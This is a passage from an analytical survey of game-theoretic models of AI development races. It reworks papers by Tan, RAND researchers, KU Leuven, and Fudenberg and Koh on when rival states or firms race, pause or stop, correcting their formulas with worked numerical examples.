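The developers in the model above are equally advanced, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two states, one of which may be ahead. Each state's knowledge of a risky technology grows at random, so the state that is behind can catch up. In every period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. A state that waits until it has fully mastered the technology can use it without that risk.

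The result depends on how much each state would mind the other winning, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity. If enmity is moderate, or if the trailing state has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, that state holds back unless it catches up. A large gap between the states then makes the race safer, much as Pawlina and Kort's stronger firm could ignore a weak rival and wait.

If enmity is high and the gap is small enough, the trailing state may gamble on a technology it does not yet understand, because it expects to lose otherwise. This pressures the leader to take more risk too. The race would be safer if the trailing state caught up, because that state would no longer need to gamble. Keeping a determined rival slightly behind could therefore be more dangerous than having a large lead or no lead.

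Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose the most powerful version would cause a disaster 30% of the time, so both states use a weaker version with a 5% risk. If researchers cut the 30% to 15%, the states may decide that the powerful version is now worth using, which would triple the risk from each use. Further improvements would reduce the risk again. States that learn to make the technology safer by waiting may therefore lose part of the added safety by using more dangerous systems.

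### Standards and waiting periods

A government could try to make developers wait by setting a minimum standard that a system must meet before release, or by requiring a delay between announcing a finished system and releasing it. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) compares the two policies. The paper is preliminary, and parts of its argument need correcting.

In Qi's numerical example, two developers improve their systems steadily, and better systems do less harm. The first to release takes 70% of the market. A developer with no rival releases at time 2.40, when its system has reached 91% of the highest possible quality. The best release time for society is 2.64, when quality has reached 93%. Competition brings the first release forward to 0.38, when quality is 32%. A tax equal to the harm each release causes would delay the first release to 0.78, but would not remove the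 reward for releasing first.

Qi has both developers releasing at time 0.38, but by the logic of Fudenberg and Tirole's game, only one of them should. The other would earn about 40% more by waiting until 2.40 than by releasing at the same time and splitting the market. Qi takes the four leading models released between 12 and 24 November 2025 as confirmation that rivals release together, but the corrected model predicts one early release and one much later.

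Qi also finds that more competitors lead to earlier releases. A third developer would bring the first release forward from 0.38 to about 0.17. But this result assumes that the leader keeps 70% of the market however many rivals it has. Without that assumption, more rivals can delay the first move, as in the model by Bouis and others.

These problems don't defeat the case for a minimum standard. If no developer may release a system below 93% quality, both release at time 2.64, because neither can release earlier and neither gains by waiting longer. The standard works because it sets a minimum for quality, which competition would otherwise reduce. It requires a regulator that can measure quality and knows roughly where to set the limit. A standard set too high would delay useful systems for too long.

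If developers must wait between announcing a system and releasing it, they race to announce, since whoever announces first will also release first. Qi assumes that developers must stop improving a system once they announce it, just as a drug company cannot change a drug during official review. Qi concludes that developers would announce earlier by the full length of the delay, and so release worse systems than they would without the rule.

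That conclusion does not follow from the model. The delay reduces the value of leading and the value of following by the same proportion, so it doesn't change a developer's choice between them. The first developer should still announce at 0.38, with 32% quality, so the public would get the same poor system, but later.

Letting developers keep working during the delay might not raise quality, although Qi expects it to. A developer could announce earlier by the length of the delay and still release at 0.38. Only a delay longer than 0.38 would force a later release, and it would act as a minimum development time.

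Qi acknowledges that a waiting period might still be useful if regulators used it to screen out bad systems. The model cannot measure that benefit, because everyone in it already knows how good each system is.

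## Does the fear of a shared catastrophe hold rivals back?

Fear of a disaster that would harm everyone can hold rivals back, but only while each expects the others to hold back too. If a player expects its rival to go ahead, it faces the danger whatever it does, so the size of the danger no longer affects its choice.

The earlier example of two governments deciding whether to cede control to AI has both features. In it, each government lost 80 if the system was untrustworthy, whichever of them had ceded control. Suppose the loss is 200 instead. A government that moves while its rival waits now expects −20, much worse than the 27 it would get if both waited. But if its rival moves, it expects −80 by waiting and −50 by moving, so it gains 30 by moving, the same as when the loss was 80.

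Researchers who model AI races disagree about whether danger restrains rivals, largely because they make different assumptions about what each player expects the other to do.

### An early model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its system is safe with probability $s$. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams.

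If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of $n$ teams chooses a safety level of $\mu/(en)$, or full safety if that figure is above 1. With $\mu = 1$ and the highest enmity, two teams cause a disaster 50% of the time and five teams 80% of the time. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If two teams with the highest enmity learn their own abilities, or each other's, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that finds it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, takes fewer precautions.

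Fear of disaster has some effect in the model, since a team that cuts corners makes its own victory more dangerous. But the model doesn't let teams decline to build, so it can only predict how carefully they race, not whether they would rather stay out.

### Why the size of the disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when a player would deploy at all. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people do. The game ends when one of them deploys it. Let $V$ be the value of the prize, $I$ the leader's investment, $\pi$ the probability that the system is safe, and $S$ the follower's share of the prize. If the system is unsafe, each country loses $D$. The leader and the follower then expect

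$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad\qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

A country wants to lead when $L$ is greater than $F$. Both payoffs include the same expected loss, $(1-\pi)D$, so it disappears when one sets them equal. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". The value of the prize at which leading becomes better than following, the *preemption trigger*, therefore doesn't depend on how bad the disaster would be:

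$$V_{\text{preemption}} = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

Two other triggers do depend on it. At the *survival trigger*, the leader breaks even after counting its own expected loss from a disaster. At the *social trigger*, the two countries together break even, so the loss counts twice:

$$V_{\text{survival}} = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{social}} = \frac{I + 2(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With an investment of 10 and no prize for the follower, the triggers are:

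| Probability of safety | Loss from disaster | Preemption | Survival | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |
| 50% | 100 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| 95% | 100 | 10.5 | 15.8 | 21.1 |

Between the preemption and survival triggers lies what Tan calls the "suicide region". There, a country expects to lose by deploying but would lose even more if its rival deployed first. A tenfold rise in the loss from disaster leaves the bottom of this region at 12.5 and moves the top from 37.5 to 262.5. (The paper's Proposition 3 has a sign the wrong way round. The gap that grows with $D$ is the survival trigger minus the preemption trigger.)

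The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies the argument to Washington and Beijing. It claims that states would race even if a catastrophe were quite likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse. In the third row of the table, a country would rather lead than follow once the prize is worth 20, even though leading then has an expected value of −50.

The social trigger is, if anything, too low, because it counts only the two racing countries. If ten countries would each lose 100, the prize would have to be worth 262.5 for the benefits to cover everyone's expected losses.

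### What if both hold back?

Suppose the prize is worth 30, in the middle of the suicide region. The leader expects a payoff of −6 and the follower −20, so a country that has to be one or the other would rather lead. But if neither country ever deploys, each gets 0, so a country that is sure its rival will never deploy does better by holding back too.

If both try to deploy, and each is equally likely to get there first, each expects −13. The payoffs are then:

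| | The rival holds back | The rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −20 |
| **Deploy** | −6 | −13 |

This is a *coordination game*, in which each player does best by doing what it expects the other to do. There are two stable outcomes, one where both countries deploy and one where both hold back, and both countries prefer the second. Repeating the calculation with other values of the prize leads to a different interpretation of the three triggers.

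| Value of the prize | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival deploys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | Hold back | Hold back | Nobody deploys |
| 12.5 to 37.5 | Hold back | Deploy | Coordination game |
| 37.5 to 62.5 | Deploy | Deploy | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 62.5 | Deploy | Deploy | Both deploy, and gain on average |

So the suicide region is also the range in which both countries can hold back and neither would gain by deploying alone. A larger possible loss widens that range. If the possible loss is 1,000, restraint is stable at any prize up to 262.5. Tan is right that rivals might then deploy at a terrible expected loss, but only because each expected the other to deploy.

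Restraint is much harder to sustain if both countries expect a date after which deploying will be worthwhile. Suppose both know that the prize will grow past 37.5, the point beyond which each gains by deploying even if the other would have held back. Just before then, when the prize is worth 37, a country loses only 0.4 by deploying first but 20 by letting its rival do so. Each therefore tries to deploy before the other, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's adoption race, and deployment moves earlier until the prize is worth only 12.5, when a country loses 20 whether it leads or follows. Here, though, both end up worse off than if the technology had never existed.

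Progress on safety could also create such a date. In Tan's model, the probability that the system is safe rises with the time spent on research. With the prize fixed at 30, deploying alone becomes worthwhile once that probability reaches about 85%. If both countries foresee this, each has a reason to deploy a little sooner. If they follow this reasoning all the way back, they deploy a system that has only a one-in-three chance of being safe.

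Such a long chain of reasoning requires each country to be confident about the date and confident that the other will follow every step. If neither expects deployment ever to be worthwhile, neither has a reason to start undercutting the other. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. That may be accurate for some rivals, but it is an assumption about their beliefs that does not follow from the cancellation of $D$.

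The model also does not measure the option value of waiting. The prize's value changes randomly, but neither its volatility nor its growth rate appears in any of the triggers. Tan acknowledges this, explaining that the triggers compare payoffs at the moment of deployment, and leaves pricing the option to later work. The omission hardly matters for the preemption trigger, because the follower has no later choice to make, but it matters more for the survival trigger, which is only a break-even point. With the figures from Pindyck's standard case, a country with no rival would wait until the prize was worth 75, twice the survival trigger of 37.5. Competition may therefore destroy more value than the gap between 12.5 and 37.5 suggests.

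### Is this different from nuclear deterrence?

Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that waits survives and gets roughly 0. If $\pi$ is now the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, the trigger for attacking is

$$V_{\text{nuclear}} = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

This rises with $D$, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. With the figures from the main example, the trigger is 37.5.

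But this is the same as the survival trigger when the follower gets no prize. The two cases have different outcomes because Tan assumes that a country that refrains from a nuclear strike will be left in peace, while if it refrains from deploying AGI, its rival will deploy. If each country expected the other to hold back, $D$ would deter deployment just as it deters a nuclear strike.

Nuclear standoffs can also break down through fear. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which a country's payoff is 0 if neither side strikes and −2 if it strikes first and suffers retaliation. If it expects the enemy to strike, its payoff is −4 if it strikes too and −5 if it refrains. Each side again wants to do what it expects the other to do.

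Still, a country can threaten to retaliate against a nuclear attack, whereas nobody can retaliate against a failed AI system. Tan adds that a country whose AGI worked would dominate its rival completely, so the loser could not threaten it either. James Fearon disputes this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon thinks a crisis between nuclear powers would be more like an auction than a wrestling match, because the side that cares more can raise the risk of nuclear war even if it is weaker.

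Coming second would then be less disastrous than the model assumes. Giving the follower 20% of the prize, for example, would raise the preemption trigger from 12.5 to about 21. But Tan's formulas leave out the loss of sovereignty that the paper describes. In them, a follower whose rival succeeds gets no prize but loses nothing it already had. If the follower instead lost 12.5 or more, the preemption trigger would fall to zero, and a country that expected its rival to deploy would want to go first however small the prize.

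The cost of defeat does not affect whether restraint is stable, though. A country that trusts its rival to hold back is choosing between taking the lead and keeping the status quo, and it would not lose the race in either case.

### Saviours and warning shots

The disaster cancels out only if both countries' systems are equally safe. If a country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, then with no prize for the follower, its advantage from leading is

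$$L - F = \pi_{\text{self}}V - I + D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}})$$

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", meaning what the country expects to gain by preventing a less careful rival from deploying. Suppose a country puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%. Its preemption trigger falls from 12.5 to 6.25, and if it puts the rival's chance at 70%, the trigger falls to zero. The size of the disaster now matters, but a larger one adds to the pressure to deploy early, so among players who trust their own methods most, those who fear a catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry.

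Tan sees this motive in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. Two rivals can both believe that they are the safer one, but at least one of them must be wrong. By the same formula, a country that gave its own system a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's 80% would let the rival go first if the prize were worth less than about 29. Even a country that would go first to stop a less safe rival from doing so prefers that nobody deploys. If the prize is 30 and it gives the rival's system a 70% chance of being safe, it expects −6 from going first, −30 from letting the rival go first, and 0 if both hold back.

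Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or *warning shot*, would not stop the race, because it would raise estimates of $D$ without changing the preemption trigger. Tan's examples include a trading system that sets off a financial crash and a power-grid system that cuts off hospitals to balance the load. Such a disaster could even speed up the race if each side trusted its own safety work more, though many people expect it to make rivals more careful. It would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making the leader liable for unsafe deployment or giving the follower a share of the prize.

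The prediction is too strong. If the prize is worth 40, a country gains 2 by deploying even if its rival holds back. But if an accident convinces both countries that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200 instead of 100, a country that deploys alone would lose 18. The accident has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, although the preemption trigger is still 12.5. For this to happen, both countries would have to learn the same lesson, and each would have to know that the other had.

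As evidence, Tan points out that the race between China and the United States accelerated in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning about existential risk. This fits the theory, but the race could also have accelerated because leaders thought a catastrophe was unlikely or expected the prize to grow.

### When danger makes restraint stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American think tank RAND, reach the opposite conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. If only one country accelerates, the careful one has a chance $x < 1/2$ of being first. Otherwise their chances are equal. If either country accelerates, both lose $c$ because of the added danger.

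When its rival is careful, a country gains by accelerating only if

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x\right)(A - B) > c$$

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the value of the extra chance of being first is larger than the danger, and in a coordination game if the danger is larger.

For example, if coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and $x$ is 25%, the extra chance of being first is worth 20.

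| Cost of the danger | Both careful | Accelerating alone | Careful while the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

In both rows, a country whose rival is accelerating gains 20 by accelerating too. The danger cancels out of that comparison, as it does in Tan's model, and affects the country's choice only when the rival is careful. The two papers therefore agree that a country should accelerate once it expects a race. Tan accepts the RAND result for the period before a race starts, but says that period is over by the time rivals are choosing when to deploy.

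Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Ignoring any income along the way, this threat keeps both careful if the danger, $c$, is greater than the value of the extra chance of being first multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. In the first row of the table, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. But if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the danger is 10 and only has to exceed 2 for restraint to last. The threat works because a country that accelerates first gets only one small chance to benefit from its head start before a dangerous race begins.

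The threat weakens as AGI gets close, and in the same example it no longer restrains rivals once the chance that AGI arrives in the current round is above 50%. When AGI is still far off, income earned before it arrives matters more than the prize, so restraint also requires careful development to be at least as profitable during that time as racing. That condition is hard to meet if new models bring in money as soon as they are ready.

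The RAND model assumes that one country's acceleration endangers both even if the careful country gets to AGI first. If only the winner's methods mattered, a careful country would make the world safer whenever it won, so the danger would no longer cancel out. With the same payoffs, a country would then stay careful even against an accelerating rival once the loss from the danger exceeded 80. A race might also continue after the first system appears. If two systems each had an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster, deploying the second would raise the total risk from 20% to 36%, which would be another reason to hold back.

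China may be more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models, which Abraham and colleagues mention as another reason to doubt that the rival's acceleration is inevitable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) argues that firms may also restrain each other when they share an interest in avoiding disaster.

### The selfish case for a moratorium

Like Tan, *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, starts from the fact that a catastrophe would be shared, but it draws the opposite conclusion. A missile mainly harms the enemy, so a state can want one no matter how destructive it is. An AI system that escapes control also threatens the country that built it. If the danger is great enough, a state that cares only about itself should prefer a moratorium.

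The essay is based on a model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, in which two states compete to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Each can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, with no risk. Let $C$ be the cost of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and $W$ the winner's advantage, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing. Let $q$ be the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. The safety level $s$ is 0.85 for a state that races, and $B = (1-s)/\sigma$ measures how much racing helps, where a higher $\sigma$ means more uncertainty about who can succeed. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival, and pause even if its rival races, when $C$ is above

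$$C_{\text{together}} = \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)q - 1 \qquad\qquad C_{\text{alone}} = \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{B}-1\right)q - 1$$

For evenly matched states, these formulas give:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty ($\sigma$) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | above 0.8 | above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | above 0.8 | above 5.9 |

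In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a coordination game and need to trust each other. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's prize is smaller, or if there is more doubt about who could succeed, a less severe catastrophe is enough to make pausing attractive.

A state with a clear lead may pause while the one behind it races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time when both act alike, and the other figures are those in the first row. The leader should then pause against a racing rival once $C$ is above about 1.4, because it would still win 62% of the time. The trailing state should race, even against a pausing rival, until $C$ reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the trailing state races, which gives the trailing state a better chance of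 winning than if both acted alike.

These results depend on the assumption that a state can pause and still win the prize. When both states pause, one of them gets superintelligence with no risk, which is closer to careful development than to the moratorium in the paper's title. Under a real halt, nobody would get the prize. If a state that broke the halt was sure to succeed, with the same 15% risk of catastrophe, it would gain by doing so unless the catastrophe was at least 5.7 times as bad as winning was good, compared with 1.6 in the first row. A state that stopped work while its rival raced could not make the outcome safer, so it would have no selfish reason to stop alone.

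*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the same condition for a halt in a simpler form. If a catastrophe is $k$ times as bad as winning is good, a mutual halt is stable once the chance of catastrophe is above

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

A 10% risk is enough if $k$ is 9, and a 1% risk is enough if $k$ is 99. The post calls a $k$ of 99 plausible because a catastrophe would probably mean extinction. But a reader replied that a leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. Such a leader would value winning much more.

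A state's behaviour depends on how its leaders judge these harms. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the international summits that followed. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but not of how much advantage a government would give up to avoid the danger. The KU Leuven essay concedes that, judging by current investment and rhetoric, the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the harms.

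## Would rivals stop if each could see the other stop?

In theory, two rivals would stop a dangerous race if each could see at once when the other stopped, and if each knew that the other preferred stopping to disaster. They would still tend to stop later than would be best for both. If each learns of the other's stop only after a delay, or if one of them might never stop, they may race until disaster happens.

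In Tan's model, the game ends when a country deploys AGI, so its rival cannot respond. But developing a technology takes years, and a firm can stop partway and see whether its rival stops too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this kind of race. It starts from remarks made in January 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

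Two firms in the model develop a technology at the same constant speed. Each can stop at any time but can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard rate*, meaning the chance of disaster per year given that none has happened yet, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and each keeps earning money from what it has built.

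### The stopping condition

Suppose both firms have been developing for $t$ years and one of them stops. If the other carries on for a moment longer, it raises all its future profits by a small percentage, but it also takes a small risk of losing them all. It should stop when the risk is at least as large as the percentage gain:

$$\left.\frac{\partial \ln \pi(x, y)}{\partial x}\right|_{x=y=t} \le \lambda(t)$$

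Here $\pi(x,y)$ is the profit of a firm with technology $x$ whose rival has technology $y$, and $\lambda(t)$ is the hazard rate. The left-hand side is the rate at which the firm's own progress raises its profit when both firms have the same technology.

The *frozen-rival ceiling* is the first moment at which this condition holds. Before then, a firm would want to continue if it expected its rival to stay at its current level. That expectation is too optimistic during the race, because the rival keeps improving. In the first version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh describe a firm that keeps wrongly believing its rival is about to stop. The latest the race can end is when this firm would stop.

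### Why the race ends there at the latest

Suppose both firms are still developing when they reach the ceiling. If firm A stops, its technology is frozen, so the stopping condition holds for firm B, and B stops too. A can foresee B's response, so it knows that stopping will secure its current profit and end the danger.

If A continued instead, its best outcome would be for B to stop and leave A in the lead. Even then, the extra profit would not be worth the extra risk. So A stops, and B can reason the same way. This argument also works with more than two firms. The last firm left would stop, so the one before it can safely stop, and so on back to the first.

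Unlike a country in Tan's game, a firm at the ceiling does not have to guess what its rival will do, because the rival will see it stop and then want to stop too.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race also cannot end before the point at which a monopolist (a firm whose rival never got started) would stop. They assume that a more advanced rival makes a firm's own progress at least as valuable in percentage terms, so the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist. The two firms also would not stop together before that point, because either would gain by continuing alone for a while after the other stopped.

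Between these limits, the race can end in two ways. Both firms may stop together at the ceiling, or one may stop early and the other somewhat later, but still before the ceiling. A firm can benefit from stopping early because its rival, facing a weaker competitor, then has less to gain from going on. If firms lose enough by falling behind, neither will stop early, and both continue to the ceiling.

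### A bounded race can still be very dangerous

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology at a rate of 30% a year. Its market share depends on how far ahead it is. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at 40% a year. With their formulas, the limits are:

| Market share of a firm one year ahead | Race ends no earlier than | Race ends no later than | Chance of disaster by the earlier date | Chance of disaster by the later date |
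|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 years | 1.0 years | 22% | 22% |
| 73% | 1.9 years | 3.5 years | 44% | 78% |
| 88% | 1.6 years | 4.7 years | 36% | 94% |

If the firms could agree on a common stopping date, they would choose year 1.0 in every row, because neither gains market share when both advance together. In the second row, competition makes the race last at least 1.9 years and possibly 3.5, by which time a disaster has probably happened. Fudenberg and Koh chose these hazard rates for illustration, but a race that is guaranteed to end may not end safely.

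The firms in the model care only about their own lost profits. If a disaster would cost a firm a further amount $D$ on top of future profits worth $V$, the right-hand side of the stopping condition becomes $\lambda(t)\,(1 + D/V)$. A firm that valued the further harm as highly as its profits would stop at half the hazard rate, which would move the ceiling in the second row from 3.5 years to 1.7. The size of the disaster cancelled out in Tan's model, but it matters here because a firm that stops at the ceiling ends the danger.

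### When news of a stop takes time

A firm might not notice for months that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the news arrives after a random delay. The *detection rate*, $\omega$, is the chance per year that it arrives, so the average delay is $1/\omega$ years. Until the news arrives, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still developing or has stopped.

If one firm stops first, its rival keeps improving until it sees that the firm has stopped. In the meantime, the rival takes some of the firm's profit and the risk of disaster continues. The firm may therefore prefer to keep racing, even though it would stop at once if its rival could see it stop.

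To find out how fast the news must travel, Fudenberg and Koh use a case in which a firm's own progress raises its profit at a constant rate $\alpha$ and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate $\beta$. The hazard rate $\lambda$ is constant and higher than $\alpha$, so each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did. With an interest rate $r$, and measured in years of current profit, the values of racing forever and of stopping first against a rival that races until it hears the news are

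$$V_{\text{race}} = \frac{1}{r + \lambda - \alpha + \beta} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{first}} = \frac{1 + \omega/r}{\omega + r + \lambda + \beta}$$

The 1 on top of the second fraction is the firm's current profit. The other term on top is the chance per year that the rival notices and stops, multiplied by $1/r$, the value of a safe profit that lasts forever. The terms underneath are the rates at which the waiting period ends or loses value: the news arrives, the future counts for less, disaster strikes, or the rival's progress eats into profits. Setting the two values equal and solving for $\omega$ gives the critical detection rate:

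$$\bar\omega = \frac{r\alpha}{\lambda - \alpha + \beta}$$

With $r = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, this is 1/15, or an average delay of 15 years. (These figures break one of the paper's stated conditions, that $r$ exceed $\alpha - \beta$, but the formulas don't need it.)

If detection is slower than this, racing forever is an equilibrium in which disaster is certain. Stopping together at once is also an equilibrium, so the firms are again in a coordination game. If detection is faster, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium, because a firm that expected its rival to keep racing would do better by stopping first.

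Stopping can be worthwhile even if the news takes 15 years to arrive. With a hazard rate of 1, disaster strikes after one year on average, so the news has only a 1-in-16 chance of arriving first. But racing forever is worth just 1.2 years of profit, while a safe future is worth 10, so even that small chance is enough. If the technology is less dangerous, the news must arrive sooner, and with a hazard rate of 0.6 the critical delay would be 7 years.

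A guarantee that the race will end in finite time is also weak, since the race could easily outlast the firms. Even above the critical rate, each firm would rather stop second, because the second to stop gains a lead before it learns that the first has stopped. This makes the race a war of attrition. If news takes a month on average, stopping first is worth 9.1 and still waiting when the rival stops is worth 9.6. But each firm loses about 0.6 a month while both hold out, so a long wait would lose more than stopping second gains.

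Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. With the figures above and an average delay of one week, their general bound limits the average overrun to about five months and the chance of disaster to below about 35%. The bound is loose, so the true chance may be much lower.

### When a rival might never stop

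So far we have assumed that each firm knows its rival will respond rationally. In practice, a rival might believe the danger isn't real, or its government might have ordered it to win regardless of the danger. To allow for this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is rational with probability $p$ and otherwise never stops. They measure trust by the odds $\ell = p/(1-p)$.

If a rational firm stops but its rival is one that never will, the firm gets only $V_{\text{ignored}} = 1/(r+\lambda+\beta)$, less than it would get by racing. Whether it takes that risk depends on how the firms try to stop. They might both stop at an agreed moment, or one might stop first and hope the other follows.

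With an agreed moment, a firm can cheat by carrying on until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If the rival did stop, this is worth

$$V_{\text{wait}} = \frac{r+\omega}{r\,(\omega + r + \lambda - \alpha)}$$

which is less than the $1/r$ it would get by stopping on time. The levels of trust needed for stopping together and for stopping first are then

$$\ell_{\text{together}} = \frac{V_{\text{race}} - V_{\text{ignored}}}{1/r - V_{\text{wait}}} \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{first}} = \frac{V_{\text{race}} - V_{\text{ignored}}}{V_{\text{first}} - V_{\text{race}}}$$

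The top of each fraction is what a firm loses if it stops and its rival never does. The bottom is what it gains, if the rival is rational, by stopping on time instead of waiting for proof, or by stopping first instead of racing forever. (The first formula holds when $\omega$ is at least $\beta$. With slower news, the trust needed to stop together stays at its level for $\omega = \beta$.)

Suppose the other figures are as before and news takes two years on average. The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational:

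| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% (low trust) | Both firms race forever, and disaster is certain |
| 9% to 17% (medium trust) | Rational firms may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what each expects |
| Above 17% (high trust) | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a rational firm would gain by stopping first |

Even when trust is high, two rational firms could still end in ruin if both hold out forever, each hoping the other will stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of this is at most $(\ell_{\text{first}}/\ell)^2$, which is about 4% if each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not.

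### How faster detection can hurt

Faster news that a firm has stopped makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by breaking an agreement to stop and waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, since that proof arrives soon.

At prior odds of 0.09, each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational. The table shows what a rational firm expects from each plan, in years of current profit. For the first two plans, a rational rival is assumed to stop now; for the last two, it is assumed not to stop until it hears news.

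| Average delay | Stop now | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 | Stopping together is possible, and so is racing forever |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Both race forever |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 | Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

The agreed stop breaks down once the detection rate passes about 0.43 per year, an average delay of 2.3 years. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only at about 1.79 per year, a delay of just under seven months. Between those rates, monitoring is fast enough that each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but too slow for stopping first to be safe.

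Better monitoring can turn a possible stop into a certain race, but with these figures only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. At such low levels, disaster is likely anyway, because the rival will probably never stop. The range depends on the danger. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1, it runs from about 34% to 42%, which could plausibly be the level of trust between two companies or governments that distrust each other. When trust is above the range, faster detection leads straight from the medium zone to the high one.

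The improvement can also be modest at first. At odds of 0.09 and a delay of three months, Fudenberg and Koh's limit still allows up to a 56% chance that two rational firms race forever. If trust is below about 5% in the original example, stopping first is not worthwhile at any detection rate.

Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 468*, reads the paper as an argument for sharing information about AI development and for tools to check it, much as in nuclear arms control. That is a fair reading for most levels of trust, but the effect of monitoring also depends on what it reveals. Firms in the paper's model always know how advanced a rival would be if it were still developing, and only its decision to stop is hidden. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races between states that may not know each other's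 capabilities. Revealing those capabilities can make a race less dangerous if they turn out to be far apart, but more dangerous if they are close.

### More than two rivals

The ceiling holds for any number of firms, as long as everyone sees every stop at once and knows that the others are rational. But having more firms makes delay and distrust harder to overcome. The danger continues if even one firm never stops, so the relevant probability is that all the others will stop. If a firm has four rivals, each independently 80% likely to be rational, that probability is only 41%. The last of four rivals also takes about twice as long, on average, as a single rival to learn that the firm has stopped.

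More competitors may also make each firm less careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. This is a reason to expect that two leading states could hold back from ceding control to AI more easily than dozens of companies could.

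### Stopping for good

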